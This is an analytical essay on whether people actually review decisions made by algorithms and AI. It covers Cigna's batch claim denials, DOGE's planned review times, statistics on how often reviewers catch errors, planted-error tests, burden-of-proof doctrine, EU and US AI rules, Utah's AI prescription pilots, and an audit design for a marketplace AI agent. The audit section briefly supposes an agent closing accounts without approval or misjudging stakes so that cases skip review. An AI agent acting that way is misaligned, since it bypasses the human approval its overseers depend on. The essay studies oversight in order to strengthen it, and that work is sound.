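Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to ProPublica, which examined internal records with The Capitol Forum, the system compares tests and treatments with a list of the diagnoses that Cigna thinks justify them. Cigna's doctors then sign the denials in batches. The records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

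One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim. The capacity check leads to a similar conclusion without using the 1.2-second figure, although the number of denials also comes from Cigna's internal records.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes a motion arguing that the lawsuits that followed are based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when Cigna uses it.

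Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans did not let an algorithm make the decision just because "a medical director pushes the button". California law also requires a licensed professional to make such denials, and Drozd reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

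This is the most direct judicial support for using review times as evidence, but Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true. He did not find that the doctors took 1.2 seconds. He also ruled that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that it had not used the process on their claims and those patients offered no evidence in reply.

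Cigna (2025) then denied that its decisions on the patients' claims had broken federal benefits law. The case was still far from trial in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed that the patients ask by October 29 to represent everyone in the same position, and that the last motions follow in May 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

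Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director, so the short time spent on each claim is good evidence that medical directors did not make those decisions. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, described it as a cheap way to find claims that the company had a right to deny. Cigna might have a better defense if its doctors had decided in advance which diagnoses justify which tests, and its plans had openly allowed software to apply the list. The time spent on each claim would then matter little, just as it does when an AI agent applies a manager's 90-day limit on refunds.

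### Review times in a plan

Low review times sometimes appear in a plan before any review begins. DOGE's deregulation plan allowed 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal, a rate at which one person could review 40 in an eight-hour day. An average reader can read about 2,900 words in 12 minutes. That might be enough time to read a short proposal, but not the evidence behind the regulation it would repeal.

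Ascher and Lewis point out that the plan also allowed 0.01 seconds for each public comment, which makes sense only as an average in which people read hardly any of them. If one comment takes two minutes, DOGE was planning for a person to read one in 12,000. These times were estimates, and it is unclear what became of the plan. When Ascher and Lewis wrote, the expected surge in repeals had not reached the White House office that reviews regulations. Still, a planned time is useful evidence because it shows how much time the organization intended people to spend on review.

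### How often the reviewer agrees

A reviewer who approves 98% of an AI system's outputs may be excellent if the system is wrong 2% of the time, but must be missing most of the errors if it is wrong 10% of the time. A short formula makes this precise. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer then rejects *ed* of all outputs for good reason and (1 − *e*)*f* by mistake, so

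approval rate = 1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the errors and never rejects a correct output. That reviewer approves 98.2% of the outputs, while someone who rubber-stamps everything approves 100%. This small gap is enough to distinguish them over 1,000 cases. The careful reviewer should reject about 18, and if the errors are independent of each other, the chance of rejecting none is 0.982^1,000, or about 1 in 77 million.

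A reviewer who has rejected nothing in 1,000 cases almost certainly has a true rejection rate below about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence level. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, that reviewer catches at most about 15% of its errors. Smaller samples are much weaker evidence, because even the careful reviewer has about a one-in-six chance of rejecting nothing in 100 cases.

All this depends on knowing *e*, the system's error rate. If the system makes one mistake in 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer has about a 90% chance of rejecting none of 1,000 cases, which would look the same as rubber-stamping. For the same reason, it isn't worrying in itself that the heads of the humanities endowment accepted over 90% of their experts' recommendations. Judge McMahon had better grounds for suspicion, because many of the ChatGPT rationales that DOGE accepted were plainly wrong.

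The Utah study has the same gap. Judges denied about 6.4% of first applications, and nobody knows how many should have been denied. Assuming the judges never denied a good application, they caught about 92% of the defective ones if 7% of applications were defective, but less than a third if 20% were.

A high rejection rate isn't reassuring by itself either. Someone who rejects 18 of every 1,000 outputs at random has the same 98.2% approval rate as the careful reviewer, but will usually catch none of the 20 errors. De Figueiredo and colleagues thought it implausible that judges would deny warrants at random to keep the police honest. Random rejection seems more plausible in a company that sets its reviewers a target for overrides.

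### Finding the error rate

Counting successful appeals can greatly underestimate the error rate if few people appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica saw. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and van Terheyden won only when an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, seven months after he had taken it. Most people would probably have given up and paid the bill.

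A better method is to have independent experts check a random sample of the system's outputs without seeing what the reviewer decided. If they find 6 errors in 300 outputs, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. This estimate is precise enough to show that a reviewer who has approved 1,000 outputs in a row is missing most of the errors, but not to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

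A sample used to check human review must include outputs that the reviewer rejected. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved and found several with very weak grounds. They could not check whether judges had denied good applications, because the state agencies do not keep denied affidavits for long. Similarly, a company that deletes rejected outputs could not check whether its strictest reviewer had good reasons for rejecting them.

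An auditor who can't measure the error rate can still compare reviewers' approval rates, though the comparison won't show which reviewers are right. If an organization assigns cases at random, each reviewer should get about the same share of errors, so a large difference in approval rates must come from the reviewers. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Applications there were not assigned at random, and several police officers said they sometimes waited for a more favorable judge to come on duty. But if they saved their weaker applications for lenient judges, the judges differ even more than their approval rates suggest.

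### Why approval rates say little about AI agents

Many AI agents ask their user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Most of these requests are harmless, so we would expect both attentive and inattentive users to approve a high proportion of them. Suppose that, on average, one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. A user who refuses every dangerous request and approves all the others would still have more than a one-in-three chance of approving 1,000 requests in a row.

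Users also refuse harmless requests, for instance because they have changed their minds about the task. If they do so 5% of the time, a user who catches every dangerous request approves 94.9% of all requests, and one who catches none approves 95.0%. An auditor could not rely on such a small difference, because it would disappear if the second user changed their mind slightly more often than the first.

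Looking only at dangerous requests is more useful. A company could have an expert identify the requests that would have deleted data or sent it outside the company, then count how many the user refused. But such requests may be rare, and a company would rather not wait for its agents to attempt something destructive to find out whether users are paying attention.

### Planting errors

A **planted error** is a known mistake that an organization puts among real cases to measure how often its reviewers catch such mistakes. The organization knows where the errors are, so it can measure *d* directly without knowing how often the AI system is wrong.

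Suppose a benefits agency plants 60 errors and its reviewers catch 54. The detection rate is 90%, but luck can easily shift a rate based on only 60 errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. If the reviewers caught 540 out of 600, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

The interval assumes that every planted error had about the same chance of being caught, which may be badly wrong. If ten reviewers received six errors each, 54 out of 60 could mean that nine caught everything and the tenth caught nothing. The agency would then report a 90% detection rate even though one reviewer in ten rubber-stamped every case. It should therefore also publish each reviewer's results, but six errors are too few to judge most individuals. A reviewer who catches five of six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

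The agency also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 60 planted errors. If experts recheck the real outputs that reviewers rejected, the agency can also estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. For example, if reviewers correctly rejected 18 of 1,000 real outputs and they catch 90% of errors, there were probably about 20 errors, so they missed two. Across the interval of 80% to 95%, the number missed is between about one and five.

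That estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the mistakes the system really makes. An invented citation is much easier to catch than a subtle misreading of what a witness meant. Nevada, for example, could plant the kinds of mistakes that its unemployment appeals system made in tests. Reusing an AI system's past errors is a good start, but an organization knows only about the errors somebody noticed, and those are probably easier to spot than the rest.

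Reviewers may also behave differently when they think they are being tested, so a test announced for a particular day may not show how well they work on other days. Telling reviewers that planted errors may appear at any time seems fairer than keeping the program secret, and it may keep them alert. The measured rate then describes review only while testing is in place, so an organization that stops testing shouldn't keep quoting it.

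The planted cases must not be recognizable by odd reference numbers or missing attachments, and there must not be too many of them. In an office that handles 1,000 cases a day with 20 real errors, planting 60 more errors in one day would quadruple the total, and reviewers would soon notice. Planting three a day for a month would be much harder to detect.

Airport security offers a precedent for planting errors. Software can add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener reports it, and then reveal that it was a test. The test is safe because missing the fake weapon lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. The screener also gets immediate feedback.

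An agency that tests its reviewers with planted errors must keep those errors from affecting real people. If a reviewer approves a planted refusal of benefits, the software has to stop the case before the letter goes out or anything else takes effect. If the agency built the test from a real person's file, someone must decide the real claim separately and without delay. The agency should also label the test afterward and leave it out of its ordinary statistics. When users approve an AI agent's actions, a planted request to delete a database must point to a disposable copy, because the test is meant to find the users who will click "yes".

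## Who has to prove the review, and when a reviewer may be questioned

Only the organization can plant errors among its cases to test its reviewers, and it usually keeps the logs of who opened which file. The person who lost a benefit has little more than a refusal letter. If that person must prove that nobody considered the case, the organization can often win by saying nothing. But an organization that must prove somebody did consider it can lose because its records are poor, even if its reviewer was careful.

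The four views require different evidence. Supporters of recorded approvals can leave the burden of proof on the challenger, because they don't think a court needs any evidence beyond the approval. Supporters of written reasons need the complete record but not testimony. People who want to know who really decided often need both, and people who would rather test the system need error rates that the organization may never have published.

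### The bad-faith threshold

US law initially puts the burden on the challenger. In *Overton Park*, the highway case, the Supreme Court let trial courts question officials who had recorded no findings. But if officials recorded findings when they made the decision, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them.

Until then, courts presume that the agency is telling the truth about its procedure, its record and its reasons. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, stresses that courts do not presume the decision is lawful or reasonable. A challenger might overcome the presumption with public statements that contradict the agency's explanation, documents obtained under freedom of information law, or evidence that the agency decided unusually fast. Kranz adds that courts have never clearly defined how much evidence is enough and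 apply the standard inconsistently.

The rule looks circular because the best evidence of rubber-stamping is in officials' emails and memories, which challengers can't get until they have good evidence of misconduct. Justice Clarence Thomas, who supports the threshold, wrote in 2019 that the administrative record will "rarely, if ever" prove that an agency's stated reason played no part in its decision. He meant that courts should hardly ever reach that conclusion, but a critic could quote the same words to argue that the threshold protects dishonest officials as well as honest ones.

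Bad faith is also the wrong test for most AI approvals. An official who clicks "accept" 1,000 times because the system is usually right may be acting in good faith. A court could call such clicking "improper behavior", but a challenger would still need evidence of it.

The government has a reasonable defense of the presumption. Andrew Mergen, a Justice Department lawyer for 33 years, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025) that it makes government more efficient and keeps courts out of minutiae. Most cases against the government are "boring", in his word, and most career officials are honest. If every disappointed permit applicant could question the staff who compiled the file, agencies would spend much of their time defending routine decisions that were properly made.

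### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were US citizens. He said that the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Ross had considered the evidence, including the risk that fewer noncitizens would respond, and that his choice was reasonable. He would have won if the Court had looked only at his stated reasons and the evidence for them.

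But soon after the lawsuit began, Ross had added a second memo to the record. In it he disclosed that he had been considering the question for some time, and that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would request the data. The trial judge then ordered the government to complete the record and let the challengers seek evidence outside it. The government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

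Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and there was no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two immigration offices, without success. Ross eventually contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter in which the Justice Department "requested" the question. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

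Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back. He agreed with the government that the judge had allowed outside evidence too early, when the challengers were entitled only to a complete record. But the pages later added to the record largely justified the judge's order. The challengers met the threshold for outside evidence with documents that belonged in the record anyway, and they might not have had grounds to request those documents if Ross had never filed the second memo.

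Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. Because political opponents can easily accuse officials of hiding their motives, he feared "an endless morass of discovery", in which each side demands documents and testimony from the other. The majority partly shared this concern and accepted that a new Secretary may arrive with a policy in mind and ask his staff to find legal support for it.

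The case is only indirectly useful for proving human review, because nobody doubted that Ross had made the decision himself. But it is a good precedent for a court to examine the complete record first, and then allow questions if the documents give cause for them.

### How judges treated the presumption in 2025 and 2026

The most systematic count is *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), published by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. By November 20, 2025, it had identified 26 cases in which courts were concerned that the government had not complied with their orders, more than 60 in which they distrusted the government's information, and 68 in which they found its conduct arbitrary and capricious. The number of cases involving distrust was just over 35 in September. By March 2026 it had reached 90, according to Just Security's *What the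 Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

These are counts, not a share of all cases, so we can't tell from them how often judges still take the government at its word. In a separate review of hundreds of cases in which judges criticized Justice Department lawyers, ProPublica found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. The department replied that it stands behind the "professionalism and good faith" of its attorneys and pointed out that a senior judge had overruled one of the earliest critical orders.

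The Supreme Court has sent mixed signals about the presumption of regularity. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the president's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, Solicitor General John Sauer argued that courts should presume the president's action was regular and not examine his motives. The majority instead repeated a line from the census case, that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*, which shares an author with the count, treats this as a major step. Thomas disagreed with the majority, and the law professor Adrian Vermeule criticized it for endorsing "pretext review" of a president. But the Court did not expressly abandon the presumption, and it has repeatedly sided with the administration in emergency rulings.

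Most of this distrust comes from false or shifting statements by the government, not from doubts about officials who use AI. A benefits office with an honest record will probably still get the presumption. Mergen fears that judges will also stop trusting the government in the boring cases. That would matter a great deal here, because most approvals of AI recommendations by officials arise in such cases.

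### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

In spring 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students. Schools treat a terminated record as a loss of lawful status, so students could lose their places and their permission to work. One affected student, Akshar Patel, sued in Washington. On April 29, Judge Ana Reyes called a senior DHS official, Andre Watson, up from the government's table and asked him how the terminations had happened.

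His answers are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Staff had run just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through a national crime database, which also includes missing people and people who were arrested but never convicted. More than 16,000 names matched. After checking identities, DHS sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department. The State Department returned all of them, about 3,000 with newly revoked visas and the rest with visas that had already expired.

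Reyes then went through the emails about the batch that included Patel. Watson had sent the State Department 735 names at 4:58 p.m. on April 1. The department replied at 3:35 the next afternoon, asking DHS to terminate the records of students without a valid visa. For the others, it asked only how to prioritize revoking their visas. At 3:50 a DHS division chief gave the instruction to terminate everyone's records.

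Fifteen minutes for 735 students is an average of 1.2 seconds each, the same as in Cigna's records. A judge in California attributed the 15 minutes to the State Department in an order quoted by Reason, but the emails show that DHS took 15 minutes and the State Department took most of a day.

The government gave a more favorable account. Watson said that his staff had reviewed the matches case by case and categorized them by charge and outcome. He estimated that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, had spent two to three weeks on the search. If that time included the checking, and they did nothing else, the federal employees had about three to nine minutes per match. The government had also found and fixed 23 false matches. Its lawyer argued that termination was only a "red flag" for schools to follow up and that Patel had remained in the country lawfully. He conceded, though,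 that the reason entered in Patel's record was "not necessarily the right one".

The quick reply therefore doesn't prove that nobody had looked at the matches. But Patel's only offense was a citation for reckless driving. The file recorded that the case had been dismissed, and he had already disclosed it to the government at least twice. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* concludes that it is still unclear whether the case-by-case review spared anyone. The names of a few students whom officials had decided to leave alone would have been much better evidence than Watson's general description.

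The students won without having to prove rubber-stamping. The California judge blocked terminations because none of the government's grounds fit the regulation on student status, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports that judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases by the time ICE restored the records. The California judge modified the injunction in November 2025, but it still protected the restored records.

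Reyes praised Watson for being forthright at the hearing. Its 55 minutes were a reasonable amount of time to spend learning how the government had treated thousands of people, but giving each of those people a similar hearing would take thousands of hours.

### When the decision-maker has to prove it

For some tax penalties, American law requires the government to produce evidence that a supervisor approved the penalty in writing. *Chai v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017) involved Chai, an architect who had helped operate tax shelters and had not reported a $2 million payment. The IRS added a 20% penalty. After the trial, Chai pointed out that the IRS had produced no such evidence, but the Tax Court refused to consider this because he had raised it so late.

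The Second Circuit reversed the penalty. Congress had required the IRS to produce evidence supporting any penalty against an individual, and the court held that this includes evidence of the supervisor's timely approval. Chai did not have to remind the IRS what it had to prove. The IRS had chances to produce the approval after the trial but never claimed that one existed, so Chai owed the tax but not the penalty.

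An agency that keeps decent records can easily meet this burden. In a later case summarized in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Decides Another Penalty Approval Issue in Deficiency Case*, the IRS had a signed approval form for the 2012 penalty but had not produced evidence of approval for the 2010 and 2011 penalties. The form is about all the IRS needs, because the Tax Court won't ask how carefully the supervisor considered the penalty, as the Computer Sciences case showed. Moving the burden to the agency makes it keep records of approval but doesn't by itself make supervisors review what they approve.

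The EU combines a similar burden with a more demanding standard. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, an organization that decides why and how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles. Article 24 extends this duty to the whole regulation. The duty exists before anyone complains, so a company can't wait for a lawsuit to start collecting evidence. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its reviewers' checks were more than symbolic. Under the American threshold, the drivers would have needed strong evidence of misconduct before they could question those reviewers.

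### What each rule costs

Making the decision-maker prove that review took place creates paperwork. If an agency approves 10,000 AI recommendations a year and a useful note on each takes two minutes, the notes take about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. The agency can't limit the notes to disputed cases, because it doesn't yet know which those will be. People affected by the decisions would wait longer, and officials worried about lawsuits might write notes to protect themselves instead of explaining what they thought.

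Officials may also get less candid advice. Courts normally refuse to make agencies hand over staff memos, expert reports and early drafts, as the Second Circuit noted in *KFC*. This protection helps junior employees tell their bosses that a plan is bad without worrying about their careers. It makes much less sense for an AI system's output, which won't become less candid because a judge might read it. A court could order disclosure of the output and still protect what colleagues wrote to each other about it.

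The harm from leaving the burden on the challenger is harder to estimate, because undetected failures don't appear in the statistics. An agency could rubber-stamp a tenth of its decisions for years and lose only the few cases where someone found a revealing email. It would have little reason to improve, and its strong record in court would seem to justify the presumption.

An organization that approves AI outputs should have to produce the first evidence of review. It can log approvals automatically, while the affected person may need years of litigation to find out who approved the decision. But the person could still have to persuade the court that the review was inadequate, which would protect a careful official whose notes are short.

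### A limited statement before any questions

*KFC* divides the burden in a practical way. The court required only a statement of who had taken part and when, and allowed further inquiry only after a "prima facie demonstration of impropriety", meaning enough evidence to require an answer. That demonstration is easier to make than a strong showing of bad faith, and the statement itself can supply the evidence for it.

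For an AI approval, such a statement could identify who approved the action, when they opened the file, and when the decision took effect. A court would allow questions if the organization couldn't answer, if its answer didn't match the logs, or if the times were implausible, as with 735 students in 15 minutes. The questions could begin with whether the official took part, and leave out why they decided as they did. A federal judge took a similar approach in a case about mass layoffs at the Department of Education. The government's explanation didn't match what officials had said in public, so the judge ordered a complete record and only narrowly tailored discovery.

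The weakness of this approach is that the accused organization writes the statement. The Labor Board answered honestly, but the humanities endowment's first record left out DOGE's material. In an immigration case, Judge Christine O'Hearn in New Jersey now sensibly accepts the government's factual statements only if someone with personal knowledge makes them under oath. A particular person could then be punished for a false statement, which is usually not true of a log or a lawyer's letter.

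Even if an official's statement is honest, the review may have been poor, because the official could have opened the file early enough without considering it. If the organization tests its reviewers with planted errors, a court could ask for that official's results before deciding whether to allow any questioning.

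## What an audit of human review would require

A court can examine login times, prompts or an official's results on planted errors only if the organization kept them. The European Union's AI Act and a White House memorandum on AI in US agencies both require human oversight and some records. But an organization could comply fully with either one and still be unable to prove that anyone considered a particular case.

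### What existing rules require

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, including many that affect hiring, credit, public benefits and asylum. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

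Four articles matter most for human review:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system.
- Article 19 makes the company that supplies the system keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the organization that uses the system. That organization must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

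The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, and two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists the purposes of logging but not the contents. An employer's log could therefore include every score from a hiring tool but nothing about the manager who accepted the scores. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. In the humanities case, the government handed over most of its documents nine months after the terminations.

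The main rules for US federal agencies are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). This memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies' 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. An agency can't escape the minimum practices by adding a reviewer, because a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. This avoids a weakness of European data protection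 law, which gives companies a reason to add a token human reviewer.

The memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact and monitor it afterward. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review the impact assessment, and whoever accepts the risk has to sign it. The memorandum requires nothing comparable for individual decisions. It calls for human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" but doesn't define "suitable". It also requires agencies to assess the people who act on the AI's output, without saying what to measure. Agencies could plant errors in the output and measure how often these people catch them.

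An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices in writing, and small pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who lost a benefit can't sue an agency just for ignoring the memorandum.

### Extending the administrative record to AI

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that agencies compile a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people could cite gaps in it when challenging a decision. It would cover the system's data, error rates, stress tests and changes, the officials responsible for it, and anything the vendor refuses to disclose. It would also state whether a person reviews every output, only flagged ones or none, and whether reviewers actually use the discretion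 they have. A system that recommends denying disability benefits would need extensive documentation, but one that sorts incoming mail would not.

If an update substantially changed the outcomes or the factors behind them, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. Such an update also makes older evidence about reviewers less reliable, because people who learned to spot the old version's mistakes may miss new ones.

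In return, courts would practice what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If an agency had tested and documented its system, and an independent auditor had verified this, a court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. This seems fair for the technical parts, but courts shouldn't extend the presumption to the human review, because tests of the system can't prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the decision.

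Caputo suggests random audits of reviewers to find approvals too fast to involve real checking, and officials who never override the system or seem to override it at random. In the highest-stakes cases, officials would have to write out their reasons, as a kind of "proof of work", instead of just accepting or rejecting the output. These ideas are sensible, provided the auditor also knows how accurate the system is.

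In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) recommends relying more on agencies' internal rules and quality checks than on courts, because judges see only the cases that people bring and concentrate on individual errors. Haim's main example is the Social Security disability program, where repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to improve decisions but internal efforts did better. But Haim also lists misaligned incentives as an obstacle to internal control. For example, an agency with a large backlog may not want to discover that its fastest reviewers are rubber-stamping.

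### Staged review in Utah

Utah's newest experiment with AI in medicine loosens human review as evidence about the system accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that it covers only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. The company's account of them is in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

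| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a doctor checks every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

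This order makes sense, because the doctors can stop mistakes while they learn how often the AI makes them. But the samples are small. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170.

Agreement may also overstate the AI's accuracy, since a doctor who sees its prescription first may accept one they would not have written. And the 95% target counts a slightly weak cream the same as a dangerous one. Utah's older pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, handles this better because Doctronic rates each disagreement between its AI and its clinicians by medical risk. In the first reports it rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's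 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The older pilot began with more cases. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward.

In the third stage of the acne pilot, doctors will routinely look at only 10% of the prescriptions. That sample will measure the AI's accuracy, but it won't count as review of the other 90%. The British data protection regulator takes the same view of spot checks.

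### An audit for 10,000 actions a month

Suppose an online marketplace has an AI agent that proposes 10,000 actions a month against its sellers and customers, and the company promises that a person approves each one. If a careful review takes ten minutes, the company needs about 1,667 hours of review a month. A reviewer who spends five hours a day reviewing cases, 20 days a month, provides 100 hours, so the company would need 17 reviewers. If it has only three, they have less than two minutes per case.

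The company could instead sort the actions by how much harm a mistake would do:

| Action | Number a month | Review and record | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a seller's account or freezing a payout | 500 | A person decides from the full file and writes a reason | 10 minutes each, 83 hours |
| Removing a listing or refusing a refund over $100 | 2,500 | A person approves, and the software saves what they saw | 3 minutes each, 125 hours |
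| Refusing a smaller refund | 7,000 | Software decides, customers can ask for a person, and staff check a random 300 | 3 minutes per check, 15 hours |

This takes about 223 hours, which leaves three reviewers some time for complaints. But the company must stop promising that a person approves everything, and must not record the 7,000 small refusals as reviewed. It can't sort cases this way if a law or contract requires a human decision in each one.

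Actions should be sorted for review by fixed criteria, such as the type of action and the amount of money. If the agent estimated the stakes, misjudging a case could also keep it from the reviewers. The criteria should also add up the actions against one person, because ten refused refunds of $90 cost a customer more than one of $500.

No law requires the whole audit described below. Steps marked "Inference" go beyond existing law and the proposals, usually by applying an idea from agency cases to a company that those cases don't bind.

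| Requirement | Evidence | Test | Doctrine behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authority | A dated list of who may approve what, and personal accounts | Match approvals to the list, and look for shared accounts | *Giordano* and *KFC*: the right person must decide | Law for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027; otherwise inference |
| A copy of what the reviewer saw | The file, the AI's output, the prompt, the model version and a label saying that AI was used | Reconstruct sampled cases and compare AI summaries with the originals | *Overton Park*: courts review the full record | Law for US agencies, though its reach over prompts is unsettled; inference for companies |
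| A reason written at the time | One or two sentences, locked on approval | Check them against the file | *Chenery* and *Regents*: no new reasons later | Law for many US agency decisions; proposed for high-stakes uses of AI; inference for companies |
| Real power to refuse | Past refusals, and the times at which actions took effect | Find out whether each refusal stood | The humanities case: the agency head's objection changed nothing | Needed in the EU and UK for a decision to count as human; otherwise inference |
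| Workload limits | Cases and pages per reviewer per day | Compare reading time with working time | The Cigna ruling: pushing a button is not deciding | Enough time is a proposal; a fixed limit is inference |
| Planted errors | Each reviewer's catches and false alarms | Compare them with a target set in advance | No direct precedent, but it avoids the questioning that *Morgan* (1941) discouraged | Inference |
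| Independent re-review | A second decision by someone who has not seen the first | Count the wrong approvals | The EU ruling on airline passengers: others must be able to verify the review | Random audits are a proposal for agencies; inference for companies |

An auditor should start from the marketplace's payment and account systems instead of the approval log. If the agent closed an account without asking anyone, the log has no entry for it, so an auditor who samples only the log will miss it. Checking each closed account for a matching approval would reveal it. The government's first record in the humanities case had the same kind of gap.

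The saved copy should include the prompt, because the prompt can shape the answer, as Fox's did in the humanities case. Without the label, an approver may not know that AI was used, as happened with the agency's acting head. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that staff should be able to see the raw information a person submitted, not just the system's interpretation of it. At one megabyte per case, the 3,000 cases that people review would take up three gigabytes a month, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

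A written reason should name the fact that decided the case, such as "Three buyers sent photos of the same fake label." "Policy violation confirmed" could apply to any seller. An auditor can test this by removing the names from 20 reasons, shuffling the reasons and asking a colleague to match them to the files. Reviewers should have to write a reason whether they accept or refuse, because one-click acceptance, as at the Home Office, makes agreeing easier.

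The auditor also needs to trace each refusal to its final outcome. If reviewers refused to close 40 accounts in a quarter and a manager later closed 35 of them anyway, the reviewers were only advisers. A sudden drop in refusals also needs an explanation. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate such drops and avoid rewarding reviewers for speed.

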